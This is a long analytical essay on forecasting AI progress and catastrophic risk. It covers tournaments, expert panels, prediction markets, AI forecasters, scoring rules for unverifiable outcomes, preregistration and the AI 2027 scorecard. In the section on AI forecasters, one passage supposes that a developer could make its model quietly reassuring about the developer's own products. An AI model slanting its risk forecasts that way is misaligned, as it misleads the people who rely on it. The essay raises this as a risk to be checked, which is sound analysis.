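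More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Following the same forecasters over time

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects new forecasts every month, which shows how people change their minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy think tank staff, so their financial interests probably vary more than those of one company's staff.

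Its early forecasts were also too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together solved three. The forecast was still wrong by about five years, but a percentage on such a small test can jump without much change in ability.

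The panel then revised its views upwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares how 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040, first in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Experts moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, closing more than half the gap between them. The same people answered both times, so turnover on the panel can't explain the shift.

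The ninth wave, which ran in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe, defined by the Forecasting Research Institute as the loss of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 as 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Experts put the probability of a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, at 62%, and superforecasters put it at 70%.

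The same wave shows how much a question's outcome can depend on its wording. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

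### Forecasts by people who are worried about AI

In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people made forecasts for 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed their answers. Half expected machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. If concern about AI made people exaggerate its progress, this group's forecasts for 2025 should have been too high.

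The forecasters' median predictions of test scores were mostly close, with errors in both directions. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 88% on a software repair test, where the best score was 80.9%, and 62% on a hacking test, where the best score was 82%. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the total reached $30.4 billion. These results are good evidence against the claim that people worried about AI systematically overstate near-term progress, although the forecasters were volunteers, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

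Some of the questions were about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI's rating for biological, chemical and similar risks would rise from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI thinks they mainly underestimated how much models could help non-experts, and may also have overestimated OpenAI's reluctance to report an increase. A question about persuasion never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. When a company's announcement settles a question, the company's incentives can affect the answer even if every forecaster is impartial.

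### Why company leaders came closest

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts from several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that anyone who had extended the leaders' six-month predictions to between six and 18 months would have done "pretty well".

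Other forecasts missed by wide margins. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed that figure in July. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by December 2027. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The median estimate in a large survey of AI researchers had been about 2054. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

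Todd's finding counts against simply discounting the views of people with a stake, because the leaders had the largest stake of anyone in the comparison. But the comparison was informal and set public remarks beside survey forecasts on different questions. AI Forecast Ledger, which checks whether predictions came true by their date, lists as misses Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger counts a prediction as a miss even if it comes true a few months late, which Todd's rule would treat as a near success.

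The leaders also had unusual advantages in forecasting the pace of progress. They see results from unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so they partly control what they are predicting. They also have a commercial reason to predict fast progress, because such predictions attract investors and staff. Progress was fast over these 18 months, so someone with excellent judgement and someone who always talked up the product would have seemed about equally accurate. A period of slower progress would help to distinguish them.

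None of this tests what the leaders believe about danger. Someone who can predict when a system will arrive may not know whether people will be able to control it, and incentives could push a leader's estimate of the danger either way. Still, forecasts of pace affect estimates of risk. Suppose a reader accepts the panel's median probabilities of catastrophe, 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and ignores anything in between. If she raises her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, her estimate of catastrophe should rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. The leaders' record may be a reason to raise her probability of rapid progress, but it gives her no reason to change the 2% or the 10%.

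### Where markets fail

Many AI markets attract little money. In November 2026, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* could pay 21 cents for a contract that would return $1 if Anthropic was worth between $1.75 trillion and $2 trillion when it went public, or 85 cents for one that would return $1 if it wasn't. These prices were consistent with any probability between 15% and 21%. People had traded only $319,365 across all the possible valuations. By comparison, Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 markets on risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures, with an average of about $1.3 million traded in each.

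Long deadlines weaken the incentive to correct a bad price. Suppose a contract on an AI catastrophe by 2050 trades at 5 cents, and a trader is confident that the probability is 1%. She can buy the opposite contract for 95 cents, which returns $1 if no catastrophe happens by then. Her expected gain is about 4% over 24 years, or less than 0.2% a year, and almost any savings account pays more. A trader who thinks 5 cents is far too low also has little reason to buy if she expects the catastrophe to kill her. The price could therefore stay well above or below informed opinion.

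Thin markets are also cheap to manipulate. A company that wanted a reassuring probability to quote could move the price with a small sum, and few traders would bother to push it back with so little money at stake. In a busy market, the same purchases would offer easy profits to better-informed traders. Vague wording also makes manipulation easier, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that markets constantly catch people out by "gaming resolution criteria".

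Employees can also trade on inside information. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces a WIRED report that OpenAI fired someone who had used its confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. The data firm Unusual Whales separately flagged 77 positions on OpenAI-related events as suspicious. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. This pattern suggests insider trading but does not prove that the traders worked for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors have also charged a Google engineer over bets on search trends that made more than $1.2 million.

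Trading by insiders can make a market's prices more accurate. But outsiders who expect to lose to insiders may stop trading, and insiders gain a stake in the events they bet on. For example, an evaluator who has bet that a model will launch by June has a reason to pass it. Insider trading can therefore distort the judgements the market was supposed to improve, so AI companies have good reason to forbid it.

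### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on standard questions. Many come from startups that add search and other tools to language models. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then produces the final probability. In July 2026, Cassi's system led the AI entrants on a benchmark described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and entries from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind.

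That comparison relies on superforecasts last collected in 2024 and adjusted statistically since. On half the questions, the systems also receive an earlier market price in their instructions. *The Copier Line* examined whether the systems do better than they would by repeating that price, and found reasonably strong evidence of this for only two systems.

Direct contests show similar results with fewer complications. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal cup on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots in a separate Metaculus contest that summer by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A gap as small as 0.26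 points could easily be due to luck.

Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the benchmark's resolved questions skew towards short deadlines and plentiful data. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells the services of human superforecasters, but the objection is sound. Alexander reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would follow if a government adopted a given policy, and that experts he spoke to thought they still trailed top superforecasters on such questions. AI systems have also tended to underestimate AI, as humans do. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

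An AI system used to judge AI risk has no salary, shares or reputation to protect. Researchers can also ask it the same question hundreds of times, varying one detail such as the name of the company involved, to see whether the answer changes. They can't do this with a human expert, who would remember the first version.

The companies that train the underlying models do have a stake, however. A developer could make its model more reassuring about the developer's own products, either on purpose or as a side effect of training it to be agreeable or cautious. Scoring would expose this bias on questions that resolve within months, but a system could forecast elections well and still be biased about extinction, where no outcome will correct it. People who rely on AI forecasts of risk should therefore put the same questions to systems built on rival developers' models. Comparing the answers might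 reveal a bias towards one company, but could miss a bias that the whole industry shares.

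## Scoring beliefs about outcomes that may never be observed

Suppose an organiser asks a forecaster for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and promises to pay her according to her Brier score. She can collect only if humanity survives, so she cares only about the penalty in that case, which is q² if she states a probability of q. If she believes the probability of extinction is p, her expected penalty is (1 − p)q², which is smallest when she states zero, however worried she is. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a milder version, in which a manager asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and will pay her only after the quarter ends.

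Forecasts of a policy's effects are also hard to score. Forecasters can be asked for one forecast with the policy and another without it, but the difference may not be the policy's effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, point out that a forecaster may expect more COVID-19 deaths under a mask mandate even if she thinks masks save lives, because governments impose mandates when an outbreak is bad. She might likewise expect more danger from AI in worlds where governments halt its development. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what would happen if the policy began immediately, but nobody can observe the same world both with and without the policy.

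Several methods therefore score people by comparing their answers with other people's. The simplest pays two people when their answers match, which discourages them from using expert knowledge. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph is more likely to be paid if she writes "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species.

### Predicting another group's forecast

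In reciprocal scoring, the organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate. Members of each group research the question, discuss it among themselves and submit individual forecasts. The organisers then pay each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median, so they can score forecasts about 2100 without waiting for the outcome. The method is intended to make matching that median depend on careful work.

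The method assumes that people who cannot talk to each other will tend to converge on the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the truth the stable Schelling point, meaning an answer that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if their answers agree. They could all say zero without doing any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three give the same answer, none of them would gain by changing theirs alone. But if the others know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and they expect it to lead everyone to the same figure, only 500 million is stable.

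Careful people do not reliably reach the same estimate of AI risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side of the 2022 tournament materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of it were.

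On short-term questions, reciprocal scoring has worked nearly as well as prizes for accuracy. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups and asked them to estimate ten quantities, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases, that would be known within weeks. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed for prizes based on closeness to the estimates of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group entered a lottery. The main measure was in standard deviations, with lower scores being better. The median score was −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than accuracy prizes.

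This experiment was an easy test of the method. Lehmann notes that the participants were predicting the answers of recognised experts rather than those of a group like their own, so they had good reason to treat the panel as a stand-in for the truth. The instructions also told them that accuracy was the best way to win. Presumably few of them cared how warm Sydney would be, so the experiment could not show whether the method corrects motivated reasoning.

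In a second study, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their pooled median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. The rankings may also have shared mistakes. The forecasters expected a stay-at-home order to save more lives than any other single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

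Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. Some had adjusted for bias in the other team. Others had left out information they thought the other team lacked. This could be a serious problem with AI, because an employee who had seen alarming results from an unpublished test would expect to lose money by including them in a forecast. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for facts in obscure articles, but not for company secrets, which opponents can't look up.

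### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 as a way to reward honest opinions when nobody can check them. Each respondent chooses an answer from a list and predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer k receives

score = ln(aₖ / gₖ) + α Σⱼ aⱼ ln(yⱼ / aⱼ).

The first term is the information score, where aₖ is the share of respondents who chose k and gₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that all respondents predicted for k (the nth root of the product of n predictions). The second term rewards accurate predictions. The sum runs over all the answers, yⱼ is the share that this respondent predicted for answer j, and α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count.

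Suppose 30% of researchers say that the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 10%, and everyone had predicted that only 15% would say so. The information score for that answer is ln(0.30/0.15) = ln 2, or about 0.69. The other 70% of researchers get ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19, because everyone had predicted that their group would be 85%. If α is 1, everyone also loses about 0.07 for the inaccurate prediction. The totals are then 0.62 and −0.27, which average zero across all respondents.

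A person's own opinion is evidence of how common that opinion is, so a worried researcher should expect a larger share of researchers to be worried than an unworried colleague would. She therefore expects other people to underestimate the share who agree with her, so she maximizes her expected information score by giving her real opinion.

The proof turns this into a case of ordinary proper scoring. Let p(j | i) be the share that a person with opinion i predicts for opinion j, and let a stand for the whole distribution of opinions. If everyone else is honest, answering j earns the average, over the other respondents, of ln[aⱼ / p(j | i)]. By Bayes' rule,

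aⱼ / p(j | i) = p(a | i, j) / p(a | i).

The respondent cannot affect the denominator. The numerator is how probable the actual distribution would have seemed to someone who knew that one person held opinion i and another held opinion j. The logarithm of the probability given to what turns out to be true is a proper scoring rule, so she expects to score best when the probabilities are based on her real evidence, as they are when she answers with her real opinion.

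This makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that no respondent can expect to score higher by lying if the others are honest. The proof also assumes that everyone began with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, that people with the same opinion update in the same way, and that the sample is very large. Lehmann reports that respondents in publicly available datasets often have very different prior beliefs, and AI sceptics and safety researchers probably do too. A prediction that one person in 16 will agree can't be checked with fewer than 16 answers, though later variants of the method need only two or three respondents. Respondents can also coordinate on dishonest answers that score at least as well as honest ones.

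### What the truth serum has got people to admit

In the best-known application, published in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked more than 2,000 academic psychologists whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. They told one group that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were under the serum's scoring, while the control group's answers did not affect the donation. With the incentive, 1.7% admitted having falsified data, compared with 0.6% without it, and 35% admitted having reported an unexpected finding as though they had predicted it, compared with 27%. The incentive had more effect on practices that the psychologists considered harder to defend. Both groups answered anonymously, so the incentive seems to have led to admissions that anonymity alone did not.

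Nobody knew the true rates, but the higher figures are probably closer to them, because few people have a reason to confess to fraud they did not commit. Staff at AI companies could answer similar questions about whether they had kept quiet about a safety concern. But the Bayesian truth serum, like a proper scoring rule, rewards people for reporting what they sincerely believe, even if incentives have distorted those beliefs.

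It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the formula. Most experiments simply tell respondents that truthful answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works well. In one experiment, people whose answers had no consequences said they would donate 77% of their earnings. People told that honest answers would earn them more said 47%, close to the 44% that a third group actually gave. But the promise is true only if the proof's assumptions hold, and respondents may stop believing it if researchers use it often.

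People who understand this kind of payment may learn to exploit it. Lehmann describes a test of peer prediction, a related method that pays respondents for reports that help predict another person's report. Online workers played a simple version repeatedly and could see the possible payments. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. Workers paid a flat fee were more truthful.

### Surprisingly popular answers

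Prelec later used the same idea to look for the right answer as well as honest ones. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. When the researchers asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered. "No" therefore got more votes than predicted, so the method chose it.

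Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions where respondents also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than weighting votes by confidence. The reduction relative to majority voting ranged from 48% on state capitals to 14% on general knowledge. On the art questions, majority voting hid some of the professionals' expertise. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counts that shared knowledge once for each voter.

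AI risk might have the same structure if a minority understands something that most researchers have missed. But a minority can also be surprisingly large because it has attracted people who make the same mistake. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong.

### When everyone shares the bias

Critics object that methods like these reward people for predicting a shared bias. Reciprocal scoring is the most exposed. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize. If she believes the probability of catastrophe is t, expects the others to say m, and gives these two aims weights α and π, her best report is

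f = (αt + πm) / (α + π).

A forecaster who believes 10% but expects the others to say 2% will report 4% if the prize for matching them matters to her three times as much as reporting her own belief. If everyone's motivated belief is 2%, they can all report it honestly and collect the prize.

The wording of a question can also bias both groups in the same way. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discuss a survey in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds rather than percentages. Experts are probably less affected by the format, but two groups answering in percentages could agree closely and both be wrong.

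The institute also found that the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This is weak evidence that the lower probabilities are right, because people with typical views can predict the group's more easily, by consulting their own. On ordinary questions, accuracy in predicting others' views identifies good forecasters almost as well as accuracy in predicting outcomes does, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. But the institute found no link in the tournament between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, so the skill may not carry over to long-run forecasts.

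The surprisingly popular rule can correct for a shared bias if people recognise it. Respondents who know that colleagues who own shares tend to call AI safe will predict many such votes, and the rule will discount those votes. If nobody notices the bias, "safe" will get more votes than people predict, so the rule will favour it.

One option is to choose reference groups with opposed interests. Karger and colleagues discuss a variant, originally for disputes about China, in which forecasters learn to predict what each rival school of thought would say. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Forecasters paid to match either panel would aim for its median, so the choice of panel would largely determine the answer. Paying people to predict both would at least reveal who understands the other side, since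 nobody could win by knowing only one camp's assumptions. It would not show how much weight each camp deserves, and superforecasters' low forecasts of AI progress are a reason not to make them the only reference group.

Another approach is to score people's forecasts against the forecast of someone better informed. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that has some chance of closing after each forecast and pays all but a few participants by comparing their forecasts with the final one. Later participants can learn from everyone before them, so the final forecast should be a fair substitute for the truth. This helps when information is scattered among participants, but it would not correct a bias they all share.

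Organisers can also check a few answers against real results. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if each answer has only some chance of being checked. For example, forecasters could estimate the results of ten expensive safety tests without knowing which one the organisers would pay to run. Forecasters who shared an industry-wide bias about those tests would then lose money. This method doesn't work for extinction, because everyone knows that no organiser will ever check the answer.

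*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with scores based on other people's judgements. The tournament tried this on AI risk by offering bonuses that depended partly on how well participants predicted each other's forecasts, but it could not show that the bonuses made long-range forecasts more accurate. The truth serum, the surprisingly popular rule and payment for predicting opposed panels appear untested on AI risk.

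## Predictions registered in advance

Most claims about AI are made outside forecasting tournaments, so the person who made a prediction often decides afterwards what it meant and whether it came true. Preregistration removes much of that freedom by fixing the prediction, the measure that will test it and the method of analysis in a dated record.

### What registration prevents

Suppose a researcher believes that a new model is more deceptive than the last one, and compares the two on ten measures. If there is no real difference, each measure has a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant difference by luck. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. She may then sincerely decide that the measure that showed a difference was the best one all along. A colleague who hopes the model is safe can likewise pick a measure that showed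 no change. If the researcher names one main measure in advance, the chance of a false alarm goes back to 5%.

Forecasters can also mislead by reporting only their correct predictions. Someone who makes 20 predictions a year and reminds readers only of the four that came true will look prescient. Readers can see this from a registry only if it includes all 20, so it should keep failed and withdrawn entries visible. People who remember their forecasts as better than they were can also use the dated record to correct themselves.

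Registering a prediction in advance makes it harder for a forecaster to explain away a wrong prediction. Like a scoring rule, though, registration doesn't stop incentives from distorting the prediction itself.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials had registered before publication, which meant naming the main outcome in advance, and none of the earlier ones had.

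Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their investigators had been free to call that measure the main one, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, close to the rate before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. They found little support for some rival explanations. Trials compared the treatment with a placebo about equally often in both periods, and companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. Improvements in routine care are harder to rule out, because a new drug adds less when patients already get good treatment. The institute also became more closely involved in running its trials.

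The early trials often had easier targets too. Ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, while only four of the 25 later trials used such a measure. But easier targets don't explain the fall, because success also became rarer among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events. A rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list gives seven successes in 14 of these trials before 2000 and one in 21 afterwards. Registration probably contributed to the decline, but nobody can say how much.

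Registered Reports are a stricter form of preregistration. Researchers send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan, and before any results exist, the journal decides whether to publish the paper. It can't then reject the paper for a disappointing result, so the researchers have less reason to hunt for a better one. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

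A success rate of 96% is too high to believe. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, a common target, would succeed only 80% of the time. But the gap between 96% and 44% may partly reflect which studies people submit, since researchers who doubt their hypotheses have the most to gain from a promise of publication. The two samples also differed in journal and topic. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, addressed those differences by matching each of 170 Registered Reports to two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on the closest topics she could find. The Registered Reports still had fewer successful hypotheses.

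Ordinary preregistration, without the journal's promise, has a weaker record. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. About two-thirds of the results were positive in both groups. The preregistered studies had larger samples, averaging about 960 people against 537, which makes their results more reliable. The comparison suggests that the journal's promise accounts for much of the effect of Registered Reports, although the two research teams counted positive results differently.

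### Vague plans and broken ones

Economists often register a trial without saying how they will analyse it. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. When researchers keep trying analyses until one is significant, too many of their results fall just past the threshold for significance and too few fall just short of it. Brodeur and colleagues found that this pattern was no weaker in the 83 preregistered articles than in the rest.

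Many of the registrations were too vague to constrain the researchers. Only 44 of the 83 included a detailed analysis plan. Some described an outcome as loosely as "health outcomes", and about a third of the results in registered articles used outcomes missing from the registration. Brodeur and colleagues also counted a trial as preregistered if researchers registered it at any time before it ended, so some could have seen data before registering.

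Registered articles with a detailed plan did better than those without one. Among results close to the 5% significance threshold, the share that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that a significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely without one. This is suggestive evidence that detailed plans help, but Brodeur and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance, and articles with plans did not do detectably better than unregistered articles. They also warn that the benefit might not survive if journals made plans compulsory, since authors who are forced to write a plan may write a poor one.

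A plan also has little effect if nobody compares it with the finished paper. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the articles that followed. In 52% of the studies the authors left out at least one registered hypothesis, in 57% they added one, and in 18% they changed the direction of a prediction. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues found that studies departed from their plans mainly in how they collected data, which statistical models they used and whom they excluded. Some changes are sensible, for example when too few people enrol, but readers need to know about them. In a sample of 300 studies, van den Akker and colleagues found that authors often did not report or explain their changes.

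Even advocates of preregistration have misreported what they preregistered. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, describes an investigation in which she was a reviewer. *Nature Human Behaviour* had published a paper arguing that practices such as preregistration make findings highly replicable, then retracted it partly because the authors had said they preregistered their central analyses when they had not. Critics could show this because the project's files were public, but it took them months.

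### The AI 2027 scorecard

Few people who make predictions about AI file anything as formal as a trial registration. The well-known scenario AI 2027 comes closer than most. Former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo published it with Eli Lifland and others in April 2025. It describes AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027, with dated numerical predictions along the way.

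In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change that the scenario puts 12 months after publication would take about 18 months. The scenario's one-year transition from AI automating all coding to superintelligence would instead last from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. In July they added a note raising the figure to about 75%, and they later gave a range of 70% to 90%.

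The scenario fixed the predictions and their dates, but not the formula for combining them into a grade. The 65% comes from averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the least flattering method, so this choice does not look self-serving. But for the later range they changed the list of measures, dropping some older predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025, when progress had been slow. On one software repair test, the scenario had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%.

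Lifland and Kokotajlo's prediction for one measure, the length of coding tasks AI could complete, was unclear because the curve on their published graph contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph and 104% of the pace in the model behind it. Under a strict registration, the published graph would count despite the error.

Critics can fairly object that the forecasters are grading their own predictions and have their reputations at stake. This matters most for the descriptive predictions, which Lifland and Kokotajlo judged to be mostly on pace. For example, the scenario predicted that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo saw no especially large use of agents this way but accepted the prediction in spirit, because agents were working more independently. A hostile grader might have marked it wrong.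 They published a spreadsheet of the numerical predictions and outcomes, so others can check or redo that part of the grading.

A more serious objection is that progress lagged most on the measure that matters most to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research. In February this was at about 17% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo say the figure is low mainly because they have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. This is reasonable, but nobody can observe the speed-up directly, and both the prediction and the grade rest on the forecasters' own estimates. Forecasts of revenue and test scores are easier to check, but someone who expects no intelligence explosion in 2027 could have made similar ones.

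### Forecasts recorded before a trial

The evaluator METR avoided some of these problems in its 2025 trial of AI coding tools, because it recorded people's forecasts first and then measured the outcome itself. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI.

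After finishing, the developers still estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. If METR had asked only for these later estimates, the developers would have concluded that their forecasts were about right.

The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. METR's follow-up on newer tools suggested that developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought these figures were too low because some developers avoided working without AI, the problem Cotra described. A registered plan would not have prevented this, because only the researchers have to follow it.

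### Famous predictions and complete records

Scorecards of well-known predictions tend to make AI forecasters look inaccurate. AI Forecast Ledger, which grades what it calls the loudest public predictions, had settled five of its 12 entries by August 2026, and only one of the five had come true. *2025 in AI predictions* graded 12 predictions about that year and found one correct and one partly correct. The correct one was Gary Marcus's forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025.

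Results differ when a record includes every answer to a fixed list of questions. Participants in the 2022 existential risk tournament underestimated AI progress, while those in AI Digest's survey predicted most test scores closely but underestimated revenue. A reader could therefore conclude that forecasters overrate or underrate AI, depending on which predictions from much the same period she counted.

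Selection can have this effect even when forecasters have no bias. Suppose 100 people predict a model's score on a test, their forecasts are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, and the model scores 50%. The average forecast is exactly right. If journalists quote only the ten highest forecasts, which lie between about 66% and 70%, a scorecard of the quoted forecasts will show that all ten were too high, by about 18 points on average. *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges this problem, noting that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI.

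Deadlines skew the results further. A claim that AI will do something by 2025 can fail in 2025, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away stays unresolved for years. An early scorecard therefore mostly covers forecasts from people who expected fast progress.

Graders who work from old quotations also have to choose a measure after the outcome is known, as a careless researcher might. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The headcount is a reasonable test of his advice about training, but it does not show whether software had become better than radiologists at reading scans.

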